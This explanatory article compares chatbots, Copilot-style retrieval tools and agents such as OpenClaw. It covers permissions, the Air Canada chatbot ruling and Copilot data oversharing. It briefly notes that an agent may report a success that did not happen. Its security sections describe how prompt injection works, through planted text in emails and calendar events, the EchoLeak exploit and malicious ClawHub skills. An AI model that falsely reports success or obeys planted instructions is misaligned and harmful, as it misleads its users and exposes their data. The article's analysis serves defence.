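# AI Agents That Act for Their Users: OpenClaw, Claude Code and Security Models Compared with Chatbots and Retrieval Tools

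## Chatbots, retrieval tools and agents: one request handled three ways

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people first used such models as chatbots, which reply to messages and leave any action to the person. A retrieval tool also searches documents or accounts and answers from what it finds, without changing anything. An agent can make changes through somebody's accounts and machines, such as editing calendars, sending messages and running commands.

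Well-known agents include Claude Code, which writes software, and OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that runs on its user's computer. Scientific American's early 2026 article *OpenClaw* says, "Whereas a chatbot tells you what to do, OpenClaw does it." The practical differences are in what the software decides, what it can change, whose authority it uses and who checks its work, as a small office request shows.

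### Moving Thursday's meeting

Suppose a user types: "Move Thursday's meeting with Ana to Friday and tell everyone."

A chatbot with no access to the user's accounts can only draft a note saying that the meeting has moved to Friday, perhaps with a gap for the time. The user then finds a slot in the calendar, moves the event, pastes in the note, picks the recipients and sends it. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, says in its product glossary that chat-based assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself".

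A retrieval tool can read the calendar and report that the meeting is on Thursday at two, that four people are invited, and that all of them are free on Friday at ten and at three. The user then has to choose a time and move the meeting.

An agent does the whole job by making tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and other software carries out. Google's *agent tools and security updates for workspace developers* (May 2026) announced tools that agents can call for Gmail, Calendar and other services. They follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists nine tools, and its *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists thirty. An agent could use these tools to handle the request in five calls.

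| Order | Tool call | What the agent decides | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_events | Which words to search for, and which of the events found is the one the user means | Read events |
| 2 | get_event | Who counts as "everyone" | Read events |
| 3 | suggest_time | Whose calendars to compare, and which free time to take | See when people are free or busy |
| 4 | update_event | That the choice is good enough to act on | Change events |
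| 5 | send_message | Who gets an email, and what it says | Write and send mail |

"Decides" here means only that the model's output determines the next call and its inputs. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents with email accounts and file access, likewise uses words such as "believed" and "refused" only to describe observable behaviour.

A retrieval tool could make the first three calls, which leave the calendar unchanged, but the fourth changes it. Google has separate permissions for reading and changing events, so an application with only the reading permissions is a retrieval tool, whatever its maker calls it. Changing one line of configuration can let it change events too. A Google setup page from June 2026 listed three calendar permissions, all for reading, and the company's current Calendar page adds a fourth for changing events.

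Calls four and five also involve choices the user never mentioned. "Tell everyone" could mean a personal email or the calendar's own notice. Google's *Events* page documents an API setting that controls whether a change is announced to all guests, only those outside Google Calendar, or nobody. An agent that turns on the notice and also sends an email tells everyone twice. It could instead save the email as a draft and let the user send it, as a chatbot would.

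At this point, Google's servers prompt the user to approve sensitive actions, including sending an email and changing a shared event, if the AI application can display the prompt. Applications that cannot display it get fewer tools.

Suppose the user has two Thursday meetings, a project review with Ana and a job interview with another person named Ana. The user means the review, but the system picks the interview.

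This does almost no harm with the chatbot, because the draft says "Ana" and the user knows which Ana to send it to. The retrieval tool reports times that suit the interview panel rather than the team. A user who notices the wrong surname asks again, but one who misses it may move the review to an hour when half the team is busy. That is a nuisance, but the user made the change and can see what it was.

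The agent's mistake has wider effects. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the update_event tool takes an event ID, a code that identifies one entry in the calendar. If the agent supplies the interview's ID instead of the review's, the tool moves the interview, and the call succeeds because the request is valid. The candidate and the panel receive emails saying the interview is now on Friday, while the review stays on Thursday and its attendees hear nothing. The user can move the interview back but cannot unsend the emails, and the candidate may already have rearranged a day's travel.

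Approval before the fourth call would prevent this if the request shows the event's title and the user reads it. The agent could also take a few seconds to ask which Ana the user means, but it would know to ask only if the search returned both meetings. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the search_events tool searches only the user's primary calendar. If the review is on a second calendar, the search may return only the meeting with the wrong Ana, and the agent would have no reason to ask.

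### The loop and the harness

The agent chooses each call in the table as it works, rather than following an order set in advance. If Friday is full, for example, the third call returns no free time, and the agent has to choose between asking the user and checking the following week. It can do this because it runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such a loop step by step for Codex, the coding agent made by Bolin's employer, OpenAI.

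The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model's reply is either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it is a request for a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, whose next reply can use the result. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. That last reply may be an answer, a report that the work is complete, or a question for the user.

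A run is one stretch of delegated work, from the user's instruction to the result the user sees. Bolin calls this a "turn". A run may contain one tool call or hundreds.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory of the exchange. It can output a request for a tool call, but the surrounding software, called the harness, has to make the call. In Anthropic's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

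In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) argues that a harness has four necessary parts and tests each by asking what would remain without it. The first is the loop, without which the system answers once and stops. The second is the set of tools, without which the model cannot see or change anything outside its prompt.

The third part manages context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window, and each tool result uses some of it. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, which can leave out important details. Anthropic warns that instructions a user gives only in conversation may be lost in the equivalent step in Claude Code. An earlier message such as "Don't email the client yet" could be lost this way.

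De Macedo's fourth part is control, which consists of limits, checks and ordinary code for steps too sensitive to leave to the model. At least one control has to work whether or not the model follows its instructions. By that test, a harness that refuses to carry out calls that write to outside addresses counts as a control, but a prompt asking the model not to make them does not. Controls also have limited scope. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a program can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

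### Ability, permission and intention

What the model is able to do, what its credentials let it do, and what the user meant it to do are three separate things that people often confuse. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is acting and what they may do. Agents mostly use their user's credentials. Google's calendar tools "inherit the same permissions and data governance controls as the user", and the same is true of a program that runs on someone's computer under that person's login. An agent's power to act through its user's accounts, credentials or machine is called inherited authority.

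The authority an agent inherits from its user is nearly always wider than the task. Google defines each permission by the kind of data and the level of access, so the permission to change events covers every event on the calendar. Google's tools for creating and deleting events use the same permission. No permission allows only a single change, such as moving one meeting with Ana to Friday, so keeping the agent within the task depends on how the model interprets the request.

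These failures have different remedies. If the agent picks a poor time although the calendars were clear, the model lacked ability, and a better model would help. If Ana organised the meeting and the user has no right to move it, neither does the agent, and the call fails harmlessly. In the mix-up over the two Anas, the model was able to make every call and the credentials allowed it, so no access rule stood in the way. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage but not prevented the mistake. Afterwards, the calendar shows a change by the user's own account unless something marks it as an agent's work. Google offers administrators such a marker, along with audit logs.

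Prompt injection exploits the same gap. Someone plants text in material the model reads, and the model mistakes it for an instruction from its user. This is possible because the model receives everything as text in one prompt, including the user's request, the event description and an email from a stranger. The harness can label each piece, and Codex ranks its labels by how much weight the model should give them, but labels influence the model without guaranteeing what it does. In the meeting example, the second call brings in the event's description, which was written by whoever sent the invitation. If that description contains a planted instruction, the model may act on it with the user's credentials.

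The harm that planted text can do depends on the kind of system. A chatbot without tools reads what its user pastes in, and the worst it can produce is bad text. Planted text in a document can lead a retrieval tool to give a false answer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that an agent can be drawn into actions that a conversational model could never carry out directly. They add that an agent with lasting memory may store the planted text and act on it in a later session. Google warns that hidden instructions in an email or event could let an attacker modify, steal or delete a user's data.

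Google advises screening what the model reads, reviewing every action, and not having an agent process emails from unverified senders. The last recommendation is hard to follow, since most emails in an ordinary inbox come from such senders. Unlike screening, approval before an action lets the user stop the agent from sending an odd email without having spotted the text that prompted it.

### Fifty steps at 99%

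Moving a meeting takes five calls. Other jobs take fifty or several hundred, and longer jobs are less likely to finish without an error. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a single answer is right 99% of the time, but five steps all succeed about 95% of the time, fifty steps about 61% and two hundred steps about 13%. For a fifty-step job to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

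This calculation doesn't describe any actual product. Its biggest omission is that an agent can notice and correct its errors. The loop lets a coding agent run a command, read the error message and try something else. If an agent repairs half of its errors before they do harm, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and fifty steps succeed about 78% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and the success rate is back at 95%.

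But an agent can correct a mistake only if there is a sign that something is wrong. Errors in software are often visible, because a program fails to start or a test fails, but errors in a calendar seldom are. After a successful change, Google's interface returns the details of the updated event, and this response looks the same whether the agent has moved the right meeting or the wrong one. To provide a sign of errors, Anthropic recommends giving Claude Code a check that it can run, such as a set of tests, and having it continue until the check passes. Otherwise "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself". De Macedo describes how an agent may then meet an obstacle and report a success that did not happen.

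The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Once the model has picked the wrong Ana, it may carry out the remaining four calls without a new mistake, but all four will be for the wrong person. When errors cluster like this, more runs finish without a mistake than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where all fifty steps succeed or fail together, 99% of runs succeed and the other 1% get every step wrong. The 61% success rate may therefore be too low, while the runs that do fail may contain more errors than the formula implies.

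Nor do all errors cost the same. A wasted search costs a second or two, and a mistaken email stays in other people's inboxes.

### Where the idea came from

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the use of "agent" in computer science to the 1970s and finds that researchers have disagreed about its meaning ever since. Willison, a programmer who collects definitions of the term, has reprinted a 1984 interview in which Steve Jobs predicted that computers would turn from tools into "agents" that anticipate what their users want. Jobs expected this to mature by the early 1990s.

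In the 1990s, agents became a research field instead. Some researchers built agents that reasoned over a symbolic model of the world. Others left out the model and gave their agents rules that linked a condition directly to an action, and many ended up combining the two approaches. A persistent difficulty with the reasoning agents was translating the world into symbols accurately and quickly enough to be useful. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. Andrew, in *What is an agent?*, calls this definition intentionally broad, and it would include a thermostat.

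Offices adopted automation that follows fixed rules. A rule such as "When an event moves, email its guests" works every time but does only that, because the person who wrote it made all the decisions beforehand. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa work similarly, except that users speak the set commands.

Language models removed much of the translation problem because they could turn a request in ordinary English into a plausible next step. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, with access to the web and files, to pursue a goal the user typed in. It drew enormous attention but often repeated steps without making progress. A few months later OpenAI trained its models to produce tool calls that other software could carry out reliably, and other developers did the same.

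Since then, work that once needed elaborate surrounding code has moved into the models. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, a 2026 paper, developers train leading models with particular harnesses, so the harness now shapes how the agent behaves.

### A new class, or a point on a scale

In the mid-1990s Carl Hewitt, one of the field's founders, remarked that the question of what an agent is embarrassed agent researchers just as the question of what intelligence is embarrassed everyone else in AI. The remark appears in Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. Willison had gathered 211 definitions from readers before settling on one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

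Some researchers treat today's agents as a distinct class. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification scheme, sets four conditions: the system keeps information from one interaction to the next, plans in several steps, uses outside tools, and can act without a person approving each step. Chatbots lack the tools and the memory, retrieval systems lack planning and action, and traditional automation lacks the language model. According to Jin and colleagues, the distinction matters for security. Researchers now separate threats to an agent from threats carried out through it, and an attacker can do little through a program that only writes text.

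The other camp sees a continuum between chatbots and agents. Lassiter and Bent measure "agenticness" along five dimensions, including autonomy and the ability to adapt. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single chatbot answer as the limiting case of an agent's work, with one call to the model and no outside action.

Current products provide the best evidence for this camp. A commenter on Willison's simonw newsletter objected that the loop definition also covers modern chatbots, since a chatbot runs several searches in a loop to recommend restaurants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores a plain chatbot and a current chat assistant on a long list of features. It counts the assistant as an agent and the chatbot as something less, though they differ on only a few features, chiefly memory and tools. The fourth *ASTELD* condition has a similar weakness. Read strictly,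 it implies that an agent stops being one when a user turns on approval for every step, even though its code hasn't changed.

Autonomy ratings are hard to compare because the scales measure different things. *ASTELD* places OpenClaw as high as the fourth of five levels on a scale that measures how much the software does without human instruction. *Agents of Chaos* puts agents that send email, run commands and manage files at level two on a scale from zero to five, where level three is reserved for agents that recognise when a task is beyond them and hand it back to a person. An agent can therefore score high on acting alone and low on knowing when to stop. That combination should worry its owner most, and a single number doesn't show it.

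The technology is better described as a continuum, but for the calendar's owner the most important threshold is the point where the software starts making changes before anyone has checked them. Users do not always know whether they have crossed it. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants misjudged when they needed to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to type a request at all because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

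## Air Canada's chatbot and Microsoft 365 Copilot: assistants that answer but do not act

Software that only answers questions can still cause harm. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot cost people money, in a case that reached a Canadian tribunal. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which originally searched a worker's mail and files, created a risk of exposing private information.

### A refund the airline did not offer

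Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower rate if they applied "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site with the opposite rule, that customers could not claim the reduced rate after travelling.

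Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee quoted a reduced fare of about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a customer could claim the reduced fare afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare the day before flying back, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and pointed to the link it had given.

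The airline argued before the tribunal, which settles small disputes in British Columbia, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was, in a phrase the airline had not used, a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Although the correct page was one click away, he found that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

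On 14 February 2024 Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling's legal weight is modest. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes, and Rivers decided this one on written submissions. The customer had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot's reply may itself have come from a script. The exchange took place almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

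Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on a false statement and lost money as a result. An agent can remove the customer's reliance by acting on the information itself, but this chatbot could not sell a ticket or take a payment. Moffatt read its answer, believed it and paid for two purchases five days apart. That gap left time to discover the mistake, but a person deciding whether to act on an answer catches an error only if something looks wrong. Nothing looked wrong to Moffatt, and Rivers found it reasonable to trust the answer.

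If an agent had booked the flights, Moffatt might never have seen the false statement. The ruling does not cover software that acts for a customer, an issue that came up later in Amazon v. Perplexity.

### How Copilot finds an answer

Microsoft 365 is a package of office software that includes Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft launched an AI assistant for it, Copilot, in March 2023. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports more than 30 million paid Copilot licences, about 6.75% of the Microsoft 365 installed base.

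Air Canada's chatbot answered questions from the public about the airline's own rules. Copilot answers from the private material of the person asking. Suppose a worker types, "When can we cancel the catering contract?" Microsoft describes the process in its technical documentation, and for this question it would run roughly as follows:

1. **Query.** The worker enters the question in Copilot, inside an app such as Word.
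2. **Search.** Copilot looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's programs to an organisation's emails, chats and documents. It searches under the worker's own access rights, so a contract that the worker has no permission to open stays out of the results.
3. **Context.** Copilot adds what it has found to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The model now receives the question along with, say, two clauses from the contract and a line from an email to the caterer.
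4. **Answer.** The model writes a reply from that text, and Copilot shows it to the worker. The contract and the mailbox are unchanged. Copilot saves only the exchange itself, in the worker's chat history.

This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft does not retrain the model on a customer's documents, which would be expensive and might not respect permissions. A model trained on all of a company's files could repeat the contents of any of them to anyone. Retrieval applies the access rules to each question, so a finance director and a trainee can ask the same thing and get different answers. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* says users can switch off Copilot's use of work data with a single control.

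The search step determines which documents the model draws on. If it returns an old draft of the catering contract instead of the signed one, the answer may give the wrong notice period with no sign of doubt. A worker who relies on that answer to cancel is in much the same position as Moffatt, though an answer that names its source file is easier to check.

### Files that everyone could already open

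A wrong answer does damage when somebody acts on it, but an answer that reveals private information may do damage as soon as it appears on the screen.

Copilot can read whatever its user has permission to read, and in many companies that is far more than anyone intended. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, attributes most of this excess access to configuration. For example, an employee sets up a site on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files, and leaves it open to the whole organisation. In other cases, a default sharing option gives everyone a link, or a folder's permissions no longer match those of the site around it. Few people notice these problems because few check for them.

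Copilot lets a curious employee find the contents of a badly protected file by asking about its subject. Before, the employee had to know the file existed or stumble on it. Willison (2024) gives the example of someone who asks "how much does everyone get paid here?" and gets an instant answer, a problem he says is caused by AI systems "working exactly as advertised". Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) quotes a Microsoft employee familiar with complaints of this kind: "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails."

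Microsoft says Copilot grants nobody new access. Its *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* acknowledges, however, that Copilot makes existing access "far more visible and efficient", and ranks oversharing as the largest data security risk in deploying it. Both statements are accurate. Permissions were already too broad before Copilot arrived, but the exposed files were partly protected because they were hard to find. Redmond recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot, some customers' permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and those customers relied on obscurity for much of their security.

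The most direct remedy is to correct the permissions, which in a large company can mean reviewing thousands of sites. In the meantime, administrators can give Copilot narrower reading rights than its user has. Minasyan describes one setting that keeps Copilot out of a whole site regardless of permissions, and another that stops it from processing files or emails with certain sensitivity labels. Microsoft also suggests a trial with a small group of users and no more than 100 low-risk sites.

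These restrictions are software and can fail. In January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the bug affected messages in users' Sent and Drafts folders, and Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* reports the company's statement that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That statement does not address the label's failure to keep Copilot out of messages that the user was free to read.

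Such concerns have slowed adoption, though by how much is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* reports that two-thirds of organisations in a survey of security leaders had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment for fear of exposing confidential data. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells tools for managing Microsoft 365.

### EchoLeak: a leak that needed no click

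In the oversharing cases, an employee with a valid login asks a question and sees information they shouldn't. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw that could have exposed private information to an outsider without a login.

Aim named the Copilot flaw EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the attack began with an ordinary-looking email containing text meant for Copilot. This makes it a case of prompt injection. The recipient did not have to click on anything. The attack put at risk the information Copilot could reach for that user, including emails, spreadsheets and chats. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

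Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Aim reported in January 2025. It attempted a repair in April and found further related problems in May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that this was on the "(very) high side" and attributed the delay partly to how new this kind of flaw was. Aim held back its research until Microsoft had finished.

Copilot's access rules were no defence here, because they governed what the user could read, and Copilot was reading on the user's behalf. The weakness was that a stranger's email could enter the same prompt as the company's own documents. Gruss called this mixing of trusted and untrusted material the basic design flaw, and said the long-term fix would be to separate instructions from data more clearly, either in the models or in the applications around them. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*,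 lists three things that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way for data to get out. A tool that reads email inherently has the first two, so much of its security depends on blocking the third.

Another flaw that let Copilot leak data, SearchLeak, came to light in June 2026, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Microsoft has fixed it too.

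The main danger from EchoLeak was that it could expose data, according to its public vulnerability scores. Security agencies and software makers score a vulnerability separately for its effect on confidentiality (who can see data), integrity (whether someone can alter it) and availability (whether its owners can still use it). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists overall scores from Microsoft, which rated the flaw critical at 9.3 out of 10, and the US standards institute NIST, which rated it 7.5. Both rated the effect on confidentiality as high and the effect on availability as none. Microsoft rated the effect on integrity as low, while NIST rated it as none. An assessment from three days after the disclosure lists no known exploitation.

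So a tool that can only read files can leak a company's secrets, but it cannot delete the files, send an email in the user's name or buy anything. This limits the damage, but "read-only" can sound safer than it is, because it restricts what the tool can change and not where the information may end up. A company can't undo a leak once an outsider has read the information, even though it can often restore a deleted file from a backup.

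### What Copilot can do in late 2026

Copilot is no longer limited to answering questions. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) describes a part of the product, now generally available to workplaces, that sends and deletes emails, schedules and declines meetings, posts messages in Teams and reorganises files. Since November 2026 it has shared a starting screen with the question-and-answer side, Copilot Chat. When a user types a more complex request there, Copilot may recommend moving it from Chat to Cowork, and does so if the user agrees (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). Retrieval tools and agents used to be separate products, but a user can now move from one to the other within a single conversation.

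Microsoft tells Cowork users, "You approve each action before it happens." That approval matters more than it would have in 2025 because Cowork can start a task when an email arrives, so a stranger's message can set off a run in a system that can send mail. Sending mail, which Microsoft advertises as one of Cowork's functions, is also a way for data to get out, the third of Willison's ingredients.

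Customer-service software has moved in the same direction. Salesforce, a large supplier, sells an agent platform called Agentforce, which Gruss named in 2025 among the products that might share EchoLeak's weakness. A service agent that can issue refunds could repeat the error in Moffatt's case, but the airline would bear the loss. The agent would pay a refund that the airline's policy forbids, perhaps before any employee had seen the claim.

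Microsoft began rolling out a further step, Autopilot, to customers in its early-access programme on 17 November 2026. It works around the clock in the cloud, following up on conversations and running recurring tasks even when the user's laptop is off. In one Microsoft demonstration, it fills in an expense claim from receipts in the user's inbox and checks with the user before submitting it. Each Autopilot has its own identity, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026). The organisation's administrators control whether its actions need a person's approval.

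## OpenClaw: how a personal agent is built and what it can reach

OpenClaw is free, and anyone may read and change its code. It runs on a computer that its user controls, so the user is also the administrator. Microsoft's Autopilot, by contrast, runs in Microsoft's cloud, and an employer's administrators decide which of its actions need approval. People mostly give OpenClaw instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram, Signal and Discord.

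### From Warelay to version 2.0

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's Claude. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January. Three days later he changed the name to OpenClaw because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

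On 14 February Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI and plans for a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, to look after the project. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the foundation is funded by donations and sells nothing. It works with more than thirty organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Tencent. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists many changes, including to installation, memory, skills and security. A later release added full backups, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026).

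OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in 72 hours on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in early 2026, according to *the lobster in the machine*, an article from United Nations University. By 2 March it had 247,000. GitHub users star projects mostly to bookmark them. The counts do not measure use, because people can star a project they never install or use one without starring it.

Companies' use of OpenClaw has lagged well behind the attention it has received. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog, Lin (2026) concedes that "the actual deployment of persistent agents remains limited". A persistent agent keeps running between conversations and remembers earlier ones. Lin adds that most IT departments ban such software by default. In March the Chinese government moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya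 Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

### From a phone message to a saved file

Suppose a shop owner on a train sends OpenClaw a Telegram message: "Find the plumber's invoice in my email and save it in the tax folder." OpenClaw is running on a computer in the shop, and the tax folder is on the same computer.

Telegram delivers the message to the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the shop's computer. UNU describes it as a local control plane, meaning it coordinates the other parts. The Gateway first checks who sent the message. In its pairing mode it challenges any sender it doesn't recognise, so a stranger who finds the account can't start giving it orders.

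The Gateway then assembles the prompt, adding anything useful from memory, such as a note that each year's tax papers have their own folder. The prompt goes to a language model, which usually runs on another company's servers. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that setup now begins by looking for AI access the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude sign-in. OpenClaw can also use certain models that run on the computer itself. With an outside model, only the harness is local, and the text of the plumber's email goes to the model's provider.

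The model's first reply is a tool call to search the mailbox. OpenClaw checks the call against the owner's settings before running it. Ordinary code does this check, so it counts as a control by de Macedo's test.

The search returns two emails from the plumber, one with an estimate and one with an invoice. The model picks the invoice, requests the attachment, and then requests a command to save it in the tax folder. This last call changes the computer. Once the model has the result, it writes a closing message confirming that the invoice is in the tax folder, and the Gateway sends the message to Telegram.

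The owner sees only one sentence on a phone, and that sentence would read the same if the agent had saved the estimate. Messaging makes an agent convenient to use from anywhere, but it hides most of what the agent does.

OpenClaw can hand the middle of this process to another harness. It has plugins for Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, each of which runs its own loop. OpenClaw still manages the messaging channels, conversations and overall policy. The same request may therefore pass through two sets of security controls, and the owner needs to know which one governs a particular action.

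### Skills, memory and scheduled tasks

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a description and directions that the model reads as part of its prompt. The shop owner might have a skill with instructions for naming invoices and the command for extracting the date from a PDF. Some skills come with OpenClaw, and users can install others for the whole machine or put them in the agent's workspace, the folder for its working files. Skills in the workspace take precedence over the others.

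ClawHub is the project's public registry of skills. A stranger's skill needs more care than a stranger's email because the model is supposed to follow the skill's instructions. In January 2026, Cisco's security researchers reported that a third-party skill sent data out without the user's knowledge, and they criticised the registry for inadequate vetting.

ClawHub now shows results from VirusTotal, ClawScan and static analysis, which examines code without running it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a skill may still install with a warning if its scan is pending or out of date. A separate command retrieves ClawHub's verification record for an installed skill, but it does not check whether the files on the computer still match the published ones.

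Plugins, which add features such as messaging channels, require more trust than skills. A skill's instructions affect what the model does, but OpenClaw can still block the resulting tool calls. A native plugin's code runs inside the Gateway, outside any sandbox. Owners can restrict which plugins may load and pin them to known versions, but anyone who installs one has to trust its author.

Memory lets the agent use facts from one conversation in another, so the shop owner does not have to explain the tax folder every time. OpenClaw keeps transcripts of past sessions and saves some information to longer-term memory, where it does not expire. A "forget" command removes memories that the system can trace to a source, but it leaves the original transcripts and any copies the agent has sent elsewhere.

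Jin and colleagues warn that an agent can store planted text and act on it later, a risk that applies to this kind of memory. OpenClaw partly addresses this risk by marking an exchange as tainted when a tool brings in text from the network, but text from other tools doesn't trigger the mark. OpenClaw also has an incognito mode, off by default, that skips the usual transcript and automatic memory. Pogorelec notes that in this mode the model's provider still receives every message and tools can still change files.

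A scheduled task can start without a new message, unlike the shop owner's errand. The user gives an instruction once, and the Gateway starts new runs from it at set times or when a particular event occurs. Pogorelec gives the example of a job that watches a mailbox for security notices from software suppliers and sends a Telegram message when one mentions a product the user runs.

An agent that runs on a schedule is harder to supervise. A job that needs approval at four in the morning has to wait until the owner wakes up, and a job that needs no approval may act hours before anyone checks what it did. The mailbox job is fairly safe because it only reads email and alerts the owner. If the owner added "and install the update", the contents of an email could lead to changes on the computer, perhaps during the night.

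### The access OpenClaw inherits

By default, OpenClaw runs commands under its owner's operating-system account, so it has roughly the access of a person sitting at the unlocked computer:

- It can read and change the owner's files, including tax papers, photographs and the key files that developers use to log in to other machines.
- Through the shell, the text interface for running commands, it can install, start and remove programs with the owner's rights.
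- In a browser where the owner is signed in, websites treat its clicks as the owner's. Saved passwords can give it access to more sites.
- With tokens for email, calendars and other services, it can act in those accounts within each token's limits until the token expires or the owner revokes it.

At work, this access can extend to an employer's systems. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* (2026) mentions GitHub and the chat service Slack among the tools such agents use. According to ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), employees often connect these agents without explicit approval from IT, and the company has no easy way to register or control them.

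Ordinary software has many of the same powers. For example, a backup program reads every file, and an email app holds a token for the mailbox. Li, Li and Li (2026) argue in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that OpenClaw differs because it combines "untrusted inputs, autonomous action, extensibility, and privileged system access" in a single loop. A backup program, by contrast, copies a malicious email without treating its contents as instructions. Li and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind are insecure by default, and see this as a general software engineering problem rather than a fault specific to OpenClaw.

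A common precaution is to run the whole agent on a spare computer or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. This protects the files on the main computer but does not separate the agent's parts from one another. The credentials and the shell are still together, and an agent with a token for the whole mailbox can still send email from it.

OpenClaw can keep the Gateway on a trusted machine while commands run in a sandbox, on another device or on a temporary cloud machine that lacks the Gateway's standing credentials. The project contrasts this with Hermes Agent, a rival from the company Nous Research, whose security policy states that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system". OpenClaw also relies on the operating system for some of its isolation, but it can add another boundary between the commands and the Gateway.

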